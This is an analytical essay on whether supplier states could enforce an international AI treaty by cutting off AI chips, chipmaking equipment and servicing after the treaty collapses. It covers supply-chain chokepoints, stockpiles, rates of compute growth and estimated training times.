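# Cutting off AI chips as a penalty for AI treaty violations after the treaty has ended

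## What the penalty is and what it must do

Developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialised processors called AI chips. A few firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea design the best of these chips, make them, or build the machines that make them. Their governments can forbid them to sell abroad. If a country broke an international treaty on AI, these supplier states could impose a cut-off by refusing to provide it with AI chips, rented computing capacity, chipmaking equipment, parts or servicing.

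Penalties that exist only in a treaty end with the treaty. Cutting off a violator's supply of AI chips might outlast it, because the chip factories and export laws would remain. No treaty limits AI development, so nobody has tried this. The evidence on whether it would work comes from export controls on China, Cold War trade controls, nuclear sanctions, draft treaties and formal models.

### What an AI treaty would limit

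Compute is the computing capacity available to a developer or a state. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) counts the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together to adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. For the most capable systems, this takes months and a large share of a company's compute, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Inference is running the finished model, which takes further compute for every answer. Training and inference use the same chips. A state that has already trained a forbidden model therefore still needs chips to run many copies of it, so a cut-off that comes too late to prevent the training may still restrict the model's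 use.

The size of a training run, or its compute, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. According to Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, and they need expensive hardware that is hard to hide, so most draft treaties limit compute.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, has published the most specific draft. In it Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. GPT-4 would have exceeded the ceiling twentyfold. The draft also forbids anyone to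 keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors at those facilities would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. A violator of such a treaty would be a state with a secret training run, or with a hidden cluster of chips on which it could carry one out. (The draft restricts some research as well, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more compute.)

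Governments are far from an agreement of this kind. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). But the American proposal for an incident alert system left out chip export controls, Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They also agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI without explaining how, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

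### What happens by default

Suppose two powers have paused the training of more capable AI models, and one discovers a secret training run by the other. If the treaty provides for nothing else, the injured state's obvious response is to stop complying and restart its own programme. The violator no longer has any reason to hide, and both race to build more capable models. The treaty has then collapsed, even if neither state formally withdraws.

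Ending the treaty is a weak punishment. In Gan's formal model of an AI pause, a government caught cheating in time gets the same payoff it would have had with no agreement, and it faces no later punishment. A state that signs, cheats and gets caught is therefore worse off than one that never signed only by its share of the cost of monitoring. It loses the other side's restraint, but it would not have had that without the treaty.

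The violator could be better off in reality than in Gan's model, which assumes that a timely response restores an ordinary race. A state that has trained in secret for some months keeps its models and whatever its researchers learned from them, while the state that complied has made no progress. If the two were level at the start of the pause and one trained in secret for four months, it would resume the race up to four months ahead. Gaps of that size matter in this field. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

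A renewed race also harms the state that resorts to it. In Gan's payoffs, the injured state and the violator both bear the cost of development and a higher chance of catastrophe when both sides advance. The default penalty does have the merit of being credible, because a government that discovers its rival pulling ahead will usually want to restart for its own sake.

### Chip access as a condition of membership

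A cut-off would come on top of the renewed race and would fall mainly on the violator. Export controls already provide a legal basis for it. These are national rules that require firms to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain destinations. In October 2022 the United States imposed such controls on advanced AI chips, chiefly to prevent China from buying or building them. Belfield describes these controls as largely unilateral at first, with American allies joining later, and says they depend on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The controls are not based on an AI treaty, so the collapse of one would not repeal them.

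Two authors proposed in 2024 to attach this power to an international agreement. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology under international rules. Members would regulate the most advanced AI within their borders, share its benefits with states that would otherwise gain little, and coordinate to keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. O'Keefe expected the arrangement to resemble, at first, a modern COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. Inspectors from a central organisation and reviewers from other member states would look for breaches, and a state that did not comply would risk expulsion, which would cut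 it off from advanced AI hardware and software.

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, set out in a paper written in September 2024 and posted in 2025, is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts its parties from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to states that have not accepted international safeguards. Under the agreement, an international AI agency would set safety and security standards and monitor compliance, and participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state not found to comply. A state that later met the standards could regain access. The restriction would affect little of the ordinary chip trade. Belfield and several co-authors had estimated that chips of this class make up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips. Belfield also warns that controls encourage smuggling, domestic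 chipmaking and methods that need less compute, and that importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent rules written by other states.

Both proposals make access to chips a condition of membership. Neither covers what should happen to chip supplies after the agreement itself has failed, so using a cut-off as a penalty at that point is an inference from them.

The inference is reasonable, but expelling a member from a treaty differs from the treaty collapsing. When a club expels one member, the rest remain bound by its rules. The agency continues to inspect, and every supplier is still obliged to the others not to sell to the expelled member. After a collapse, there may be no agency to determine who complied, and each supplier state must decide under its own law whether to keep refusing to sell. Belfield and O'Keefe also did not put China at the centre of the arrangement.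 Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely than one that included it, and O'Keefe left open whether states other than democracies should be able to join. The United States and China would jointly lead a treaty of the kind Scher and colleagues propose, so the penalty would have to do more than either Belfield or O'Keefe had in mind.

### Four conditions

To work after the treaty has ended, a chip cut-off must hurt the violator, take effect in time, and not depend on the treaty still being in force. The violator must also believe beforehand that it would happen.

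A cut-off stops new deliveries but leaves the violator with the chips it already has, so the damage depends on how quickly those chips lose their value, how soon the violator can make its own and how many it can smuggle in. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation is out of date within years or even months and a developer without new ones cannot keep up. This argument is persuasive for a company that must compete year after year, but less so for a state attempting a breakout, a rush to build prohibited AI before others can stop it or catch up. Such a state may need its chips for only one decisive effort.

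The penalty also works only if there is trade to stop. Belfield described the controls of 2024 as closing off all of China's access to advanced chips, and a country already cut off has little more to lose. The supplier states would have to sell it chips under the treaty before they could threaten to stop, and every chip they sold would add to the stock it could use after a cut-off. O'Keefe identified a similar problem with benefit-sharing. A state might accept compute and trained models from the other members, then leave the agreement and keep them.

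The penalty has to take effect within the response window, the time in which other states can still act usefully against a secret advance. A cut-off works slowly because it limits the growth of the violator's compute but leaves the state with the chips it already has. If its compute would otherwise have doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes for a leading developer, a complete cut-off with no domestic production would leave it with half the compute it would have had after six months and a quarter after a year. This would seriously hinder a breakout that needed two years but barely affect one that needed three months. Against the faster breakout, the cut-off could only restrict what came afterwards, such as how widely the state could run its new models or how fast it could train their successors.

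Whether the penalty survives the end of the treaty depends on both law and politics. Export control laws do not lapse when a treaty does, and the firms they govern keep their skills and machinery. But a government can grant export licences as easily as it refuses them, and a cut-off requires several governments to keep refusing at the same time, at some cost to their own companies, with no treaty obliging them to do so.

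Finally, a penalty deters only a state that expects to suffer it. The threat of a renewed race is credible almost automatically, because the injured state would want to restart anyway. A cut-off is less credible because the firms that would enforce it want to sell chips, and a government tempted to cheat may guess that the firms or their governments will lose their resolve. The state must also expect to receive chips if it complies. If it believes the suppliers will deny it advanced chips whatever it does, complying gains it none. Belfield expected the American controls to continue for the foreseeable future because both parties supported them.

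## What can be withheld, and from which states

An American company usually designs an AI chip, a Taiwanese company manufactures it with machines from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and South Korean factories supply most of its memory. Supplier states could impose a cut-off at any step that few firms can perform, but not equally on every state, because some possible violators own part of the supply chain.

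### The production chain

The leading AI chip designers are American. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a key component, by value in 2025. Design is one of the easier steps to imitate, and Huawei and Cambricon in China already design AI chips. But designers rely on specialised software to lay out and check their circuits. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, held 31 and 30 percent of that software market in 2024, and Germany's Siemens held 13 percent, according to the market researcher TrendForce (2025). In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told all three to stop selling to China without a licence. It lifted the restriction in July, and Synopsys expected to restore full support within three business days, TrendForce reported.

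Manufacturing equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a former White House official's testimony to the US Congress. Five firms hold 80 to 85 percent of the equipment market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The same five led in 2025, when ASML took $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

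The hardest machine to replace is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and the vapour gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which mirrors direct onto the wafer. Only ASML makes these machines, which contain over 100,000 parts and cost $150 million to $400 million each, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). ASML also ships 90 percent of the next-best type, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A factory can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

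McGuire told Congress that ASML's chief executive has said China will need 10 to 15 years to match the company's best machines. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Chinese suppliers caught up quickly in electric cars but not in chipmaking equipment, and attributes the difference mainly to complexity, not to export controls. ASML could not easily build its machines without foreign help either. It gets light sources from Cymer in California, and two of its key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German, as Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) notes.

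Taiwan's TSMC had 75 percent of the world market for contract chipmaking in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72 percent a year earlier. Counterpoint Research puts South Korea's Samsung second with 6 percent and China's SMIC third with 5. These figures cover all kinds of chips. TSMC's share of the most advanced processors is around 90 percent, according to If Anyone Builds It, a website that carries a draft AI treaty. Its competitors Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest, two-nanometre generation to market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Counterpoint judges that Samsung must still raise its yield, the proportion of chips that work, to win orders for advanced chips.

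HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make almost all of it. SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Either way, the two South Korean firms hold more than four-fifths of the market. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has reached 10 percent of the wider memory market but does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM ranking.

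Advanced packaging joins the processor and the HBM into one unit. TSMC's method, CoWoS, dominates. TrendForce estimates that TSMC could package 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, out of an industry total approaching 200,000. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI treaties, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. That may change, because CoWoS has been scarce since 2023 and customers have taken orders to other packaging firms such as SPIL and Amkor, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. TrendForce also reports that Intel plans to use a rival method in high-volume production for customers in 2027.

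Packaging and HBM are also the steps where a cut-off would do the least damage to other trade. Epoch AI found that the four American designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor production. A government that refused to supply a violator with HBM or packaging would therefore restrict AI while leaving most phones and ordinary computers unaffected.

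Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the finished chips in servers with power supplies, cooling and network links. This is probably the easiest step to replace, because it doesn't require any machine that only one company can build. *If Anyone Builds It* lists server assembly among the steps that treaty inspectors should monitor. Server assembly is more useful for counting chips than for denying them to a state.

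Some suppliers still have leverage over a customer after delivery. ASML's machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to AEI, and ASML often does this work itself inside Chinese factories.

### How soon each loss would hurt

The goods and services that supplier states could withhold differ greatly in how fast a violator would notice their absence.

| What suppliers withhold | When the violator feels it | States best placed to withhold it |
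|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | At once | The United States and other hosts of large data centres |
| Servicing and spare parts | Within months | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States |
| New AI chips and HBM | Over one or two years | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea |
| Chipmaking equipment | Over many years | The Netherlands, the United States, Japan |

A customer who rents compute never holds the chips, so the provider can end access by closing an account. Chinese developers have rented compute in this way. A Shanghai start-up, for example, reached Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through an arrangement in Indonesia, according to Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to put such remote access under export controls. But a government would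 be unlikely to do a secret training run on foreign computers, where the owner might notice, so losing rented compute would mostly hurt the violator's ordinary companies. It could slow the forbidden project only indirectly, if those companies then competed with it for chips at home.

Cutting off maintenance would also affect the violator's chip factories. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report summarised by TrendForce, estimates that China's DUV machines would deteriorate sharply within a year without ASML's upkeep. But Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories have bought sensors, optical parts and wafer stages on secondary markets, some from dismantled machines, and had independent engineers install them. TrendForce doubts that outsiders can fully replace the precision parts, proprietary software and process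 settings of high-end machines. Still, a year may be too short an estimate for a country that expected the ban and stockpiled parts.

A cutoff could take effect immediately for EUV machines. Evertiq's *ASML* cites a Bloomberg report that ASML has told the Dutch government it can disable them remotely. The machines also need so many technicians that they would stop soon after the staff left. The discussion concerned a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC runs many of the machines. China has none, so this threat would work only against other violators.

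A ban on new chips takes longer to hurt the violator because it only slows the growth of its compute. A ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) puts the same pressure on a state that makes its own processors but not the memory they use.

Design software does not fit neatly into this order. American firms can withdraw it within days, as they did in 2025, but this disrupts only chips that are still being designed, and factories can keep making chips whose designs are finished.

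A ban on chips would work much faster if suppliers could also switch off chips they had already sold. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a mechanism called offline licensing. Each licence lets a chip do a fixed amount of work, after which the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains a new licence. After a treaty collapsed, the supplier could stop issuing licences. Governments could not rely on this yet. CNAS warns that manufacturers do not normally design such mechanisms to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, such as a violator state.

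Bans on chipmaking equipment take the longest to hurt, but their effects last. AI chips typically serve for only a few years, whereas the machines that make them can keep producing for many. The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It therefore presumes approval for chip sales between member states but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. The concern was that a country might join, build up a chip industry with imported machines and then withdraw. By then a ban on new machines would come too late to prevent production, and only refusing servicing and parts could still reduce it.

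### Importers and China

The penalty is strongest against a country that buys its AI chips and makes none. Withholding any item in the table except equipment and its upkeep would hurt such a country. It also could not build a replacement industry in secret because, as Koopmanschap and Barten argue, a factory that makes leading AI chips is currently too large and complex to hide. It could keep using its existing chips, smuggle in more, or get them from China if China does not join the cut-off. For now, China has few to spare. AEI estimates China's production capacity at 1 to 2 percent of the American-led supply chain's, far less than Chinese AI companies need.

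China already suffers part of the penalty. The Netherlands has restricted EUV exports since 2019 (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026, *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*), and American firms may not supply or service China's most advanced factories. But the total ban on advanced chips that Belfield described has loosened. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, with shipments to China limited to half the volume of American sales. Esposito and Sergi write that Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for the year. Beijing, however, has indicated that it will approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances.

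Much more trade continues in chipmaking equipment, so supplier states still have something to withhold. By McGuire's figures, the three leading American toolmakers sold China over $20 billion worth in 2024, ASML sold over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron over $5.5 billion. China bought 90 of ASML's DUV immersion machines that year, 70 percent of the total. The most useful remaining threat is probably to end ASML's servicing, because McGuire thinks China likely could not keep its DUV machines running without it. The Netherlands would have to decide to end it, or the United States would have to be willing to force the Netherlands to do so.

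The penalty would still be only partial against China, because its factories already make AI chips. AEI expects them to be able to fabricate Huawei's target of 1.6 million processors in 2026. A full cut-off could keep China's compute well below what it would otherwise have been, and a servicing ban could reduce its chip output, but neither would take away the chips it already had or stop it from making more.

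### Violators that are suppliers themselves

The Netherlands makes the most important machine in the chip supply chain but no leading AI chips, so it depends on imports for chips and rented compute. The United States could also block Cymer's light sources and other American parts, but ASML would then struggle to build machines. That would harm every advanced chip factory in the world, including those that serve American designers. The punishing states would do better to refuse the Netherlands AI chips and compute while continuing to supply ASML.

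Even this milder penalty would be risky, because the Dutch could respond by withholding ASML's exports and technicians, and other European governments might support them. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to the technology news site IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Xinhua reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition to the bill when European trade ministers met in late November 2026. But that dispute was about trade with a third country, and European governments might be less protective of a neighbour that had broken an AI treaty.

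South Korea would be harder to punish by withholding chips, because Samsung makes both advanced processors and HBM. But South Korean factories rely on the same American, Dutch and Japanese equipment firms as everyone else's, and a ban on machines, parts and servicing could eventually cripple those factories. The punishing states would then lose the source of more than four-fifths of the world's HBM and would make fewer AI chips themselves. South Korea could threaten to stop HBM exports first.

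### What others could withhold from Washington

The United States is the least vulnerable to a cut-off, although it could not make its AI chips alone. TSMC fabricates and packages most of them in Taiwan. If Taiwan stopped deliveries, American designers could turn to Intel and to the plants that TSMC and Samsung have been building in Arizona and Texas with American subsidies, but these would not replace the lost volume soon. A South Korean ban on HBM would leave Micron as the main source, which has 18 percent of the market and could meet only about a fifth of what the four big American designers use. The Netherlands could withdraw ASML's technicians from every EUV machine in the United States, which would undermine the domestic plants.

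Any one of these three governments could therefore seriously harm American AI within a year or two, but could do little in the first weeks. American companies own large stocks of chips and rent out more compute than they need to rent from abroad.

It is much more doubtful that any of them would try. The United States could retaliate against each, since its firms supply components and software that the others cannot replace. It also claims legal authority over much of what they produce through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The 2024 version covers any chipmaking machine that contains a chip made with American tools. McGuire notes that every chipmaking machine contains an advanced chip, and that nobody can make such a chip without American technology, so foreign firms have almost no way to design around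 the rule. The version McGuire described exempts 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but Washington could withdraw the exemption from any country that joined a cut-off against it.

Other ties would also discourage supplier states from cutting off the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection, and American designers are by far the largest buyers of HBM and advanced packaging. The first government to act would face retaliation alone unless the others had agreed in advance to follow. Supplier states have coordinated controls on exports to China at American urging, but against the United States they would have to coordinate without the country that has led every such effort.

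### A penalty that one rival holds

In a treaty between the United States and China, this gives the two sides different reasons to comply. China would face a renewed race and a loss of chips, equipment and servicing if it cheated, while the United States would probably face only the renewed race, which in Gan's model is no worse than having had no treaty. China's economic leverage comes mostly from goods outside the chip supply chain, such as rare earth metals.

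One advantage of the imbalance for a treaty is that the United States could reward Chinese compliance with access to advanced chips, which China lacks, as well as punish violations by cutting off that access. American negotiators might accept more limits on their own country's programmes if they had this safeguard against a Chinese breach.

But China would have to trust its rival to judge when the penalty was due. Washington could cut off supplies over a disputed accusation, or for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Chinese officials have recent reasons to fear this. The ban on design software came without warning and lasted little more than a month, and the Trump administration has switched several times between restricting and permitting Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Esposito and Sergi argue that each reversal makes the United States less credible as a supplier and speeds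 up China's drive for self-sufficiency.

China can limit the harm from a future cutoff by not becoming dependent on imported chips, which could explain its reluctance to approve H200 purchases. Other suppliers also have an incentive to avoid dependence. CNAS warns that broad controls encourage foreign firms to remove American companies from their supply chains, which would weaken American leverage over time.

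The interests of the United States and China are more closely aligned when the violator is a third country. Neither would want a chip-importing country to build what both had agreed not to build, and neither would be giving its rival a means of punishing it. China would have to join the cut-off for it to work, because Huawei would otherwise be the violator's obvious alternative supplier.

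## How long a violator's existing chips would serve it

A violator's installed chips would keep running after a cut-off. Its compute may even rise for a few months, especially if it took a large delivery just before the ban, because new chips take weeks or months to come into use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes a delay of four months for Huawei's chips.

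### The size of the stock

AI chips differ so much in computing power that a simple count of them is misleading, so Epoch AI measures stocks in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by multiplying the number of chips by how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second relative to an H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 of the weaker 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI counts each 910B as 0.35 of an H100, so these 1.5 million chips amount to roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents.

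At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten give 20.2 million as a number of chips, 1.12 million of them in China, but both figures match Epoch AI's totals for computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and those of all Chinese companies combined at just over 5 percent.

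The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median brings China to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but that figure includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and would lose immediately in a cut-off.

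Customs records point to a similar share. Since 2022, about 10 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China's share by number of chips is 18 percent, which is higher because so many of its chips are weak. In September 2026, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said China had 21 percent of "global computing capacity", according to *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). He gave the United States only 46 percent, so his measure probably covers much more than AI chips.

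The world's stock of AI chips has grown a great deal since the end of 2025. It would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li measured for Epoch AI in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

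### How long chips last

AI hardware generally lasts several years. Epoch AI says the exact lifespan is disputed, but it thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Colossus 1, one of the oldest very large sites, reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a leading developer, as its user.

Companies also retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space. A state that cannot buy newer chips would probably keep its old ones well past the age at which a cloud company would replace them. It would have trouble getting spare parts, but it could strip them from servers that had already failed.

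The example below assumes that a violator loses 15 percent of its chips a year, which is not a measured failure rate. At that rate, the violator would have half its chips left after a little over four years, which fits the usual description of their life as "several years". The rate might be lower for a careful operator and higher for one that ran its chips hard without spare parts.

### Buying before the ban

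A government that expects a cut-off can buy chips before it starts. China has had several chances to do this, and the sales figures give mixed evidence on how much it stockpiled.

In October 2023 the United States banned the export of two chips that Nvidia had adapted for China, the A800 and the H800. Epoch AI estimates that sales of the H800 rose from about 32,000 in the second quarter of that year to 57,000 in the third, the last full quarter before the ban. Buyers probably weren't rushing to beat the ban, since H800 sales grew 76 percent while sales of its unrestricted counterparts, the H100 and H200, grew 72 percent, and A800 sales hardly changed. Chinese buyers may have wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply.

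Sales of the later H20 better fit the idea of early buying. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of them before sales stopped in April 2025. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 total about 963,000, which leaves over 500,000 for the few months of 2025 before the ban, compared with 325,000 in the last quarter of 2024. Demand for AI was also growing, so fear of a ban may explain only part of the increase.

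The largest known pile of finished chips is in Hong Kong. About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting there for shipment to the mainland in November 2026, according to a Reuters report that Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays. Since Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100-equivalent, the pile equals about a third of China's stock at the end of 2025. At the $25,000 a chip that Epoch AI assumes, it is worth $15 billion, which a large state could afford. (Stockpiles of parts matter too: Huawei has been drawing on stored foreign HBM to make its own chips, Epoch AI notes.)

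Under a treaty, a government might not need to hide its reserve, because the monitored facilities that Scher and colleagues propose would be on its own territory. If the treaty collapsed and the inspectors left, the violator would keep every chip it had lawfully bought. Those chips would serve as its reserve unless the treaty had capped the size of the legal stock.

### Falling behind

The growth of the largest data centres supports Belfield's argument that advanced chips are hard to stockpile. Colossus 1 was the largest when it reached 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Its successor in Tennessee, Colossus 2, has about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye put at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 therefore has roughly eleven times the capacity Colossus 1 had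 when it set the record two years earlier.

A simple model shows how fast a whole country would fall behind. Suppose that a violator starts with 10 percent as much compute as the coalition of states that cuts it off. This is close to China's position at the end of 2025, when it had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents and the rest of the world about 18 million. The violator gets no new chips and loses 15 percent of its old ones each year, while the coalition's compute doubles every *d* years. After *t* years the violator's compute, as a percentage of the coalition's, is

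10 × 0.85^*t* ÷ 2^(*t*/*d*).

| Time since the cut-off | Violator's chips still running | Relative compute if the coalition doubles every 6 months | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 85% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| 2 years | 72% | 0.45% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 years | 61% | 0.10% | 0.38% | 0.77% |

Gan assumes a doubling time of six months for a leading developer, which is a little too fast for the world as a whole. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI compute has doubled every seven months on average since 2022. Growth has slowed. According to Epoch AI, the compute that companies add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The nine-month column is therefore probably the best guide to the present.

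On any of these assumptions, the violator can no longer compete within a couple of years, so Belfield is right about a developer that must keep up. But this is mostly because the coalition keeps adding compute. If the coalition's compute doubles every six months, the violator's relative compute falls 22-fold in two years. The coalition's growth accounts for a factor of 16 and the failure of old chips for a factor of only 1.4. If the coalition stopped adding compute, for instance because its members still wanted to pause AI development, the violator would have 8.5 percent of the coalition's compute after one year and 7.2 percent after two. The penalty therefore works best if the coalition's members are in the AI race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

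Newer chips also differ from old ones in ways that H100-equivalents don't measure. Using an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, Epoch AI's Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A violator with old chips would therefore fall behind faster at running agents than the table suggests. The H20 is an exception because its memory is unusually fast. The 1.5 million that China bought come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk considers the chip arguably better than an H100 at serving finished models.

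A developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for this reason that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI, a view that ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimated that Chinese companies using Nvidia's older Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200, could match the best American AI supercomputers. Training would cost them about 50 percent more, and inference one to five times as much. These estimates apply to a buyer who can keep ordering chips. After a cut-off, a violator could build a larger cluster only by taking chips from other domestic users, though a government could order that.

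### What the old chips can still train

The violator can still do more than its declining relative compute suggests, because a given training run does not need more computing when a rival buys more chips.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, their limit for unmonitored chips, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. That is about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, roughly half of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days and one of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 117 days.

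The same arithmetic gives the times for other runs and stocks. The last column assumes that all of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025 is used for a single run.

| Size of training run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1.8 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 117 days | 12 days | Under a day |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 years | 58 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 years | 117 days | 6 days |
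| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 640 years | 64 years | 3.6 years |

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use as much compute as the training of Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. Belfield thought developers could reach the size in the bottom row by 2030.

These training runs would hardly depend on new deliveries. At a loss of 15 percent a year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 5 percent of them during a 117-day run, and the run would finish three or four days late. Even a cluster of 10,000 chips is worrying, because the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use puts a site of that size near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. A violator with such a site could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in the draft treaty, in about four months.

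In practice, training would take longer. Large clusters often run at less than half their peak speed, and at a quarter of peak speed, every time in the table would double. A developer also needs compute for experiments and failed attempts, in addition to the final run. A state could not easily use all its chips to train one model, because they are of different makes and are spread across many sites. In a broad search of Chinese AI data centres, Cottier and Bye found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. With its 81,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger would need about 144 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, or longer if its Ascend chips perform worse than their specifications.

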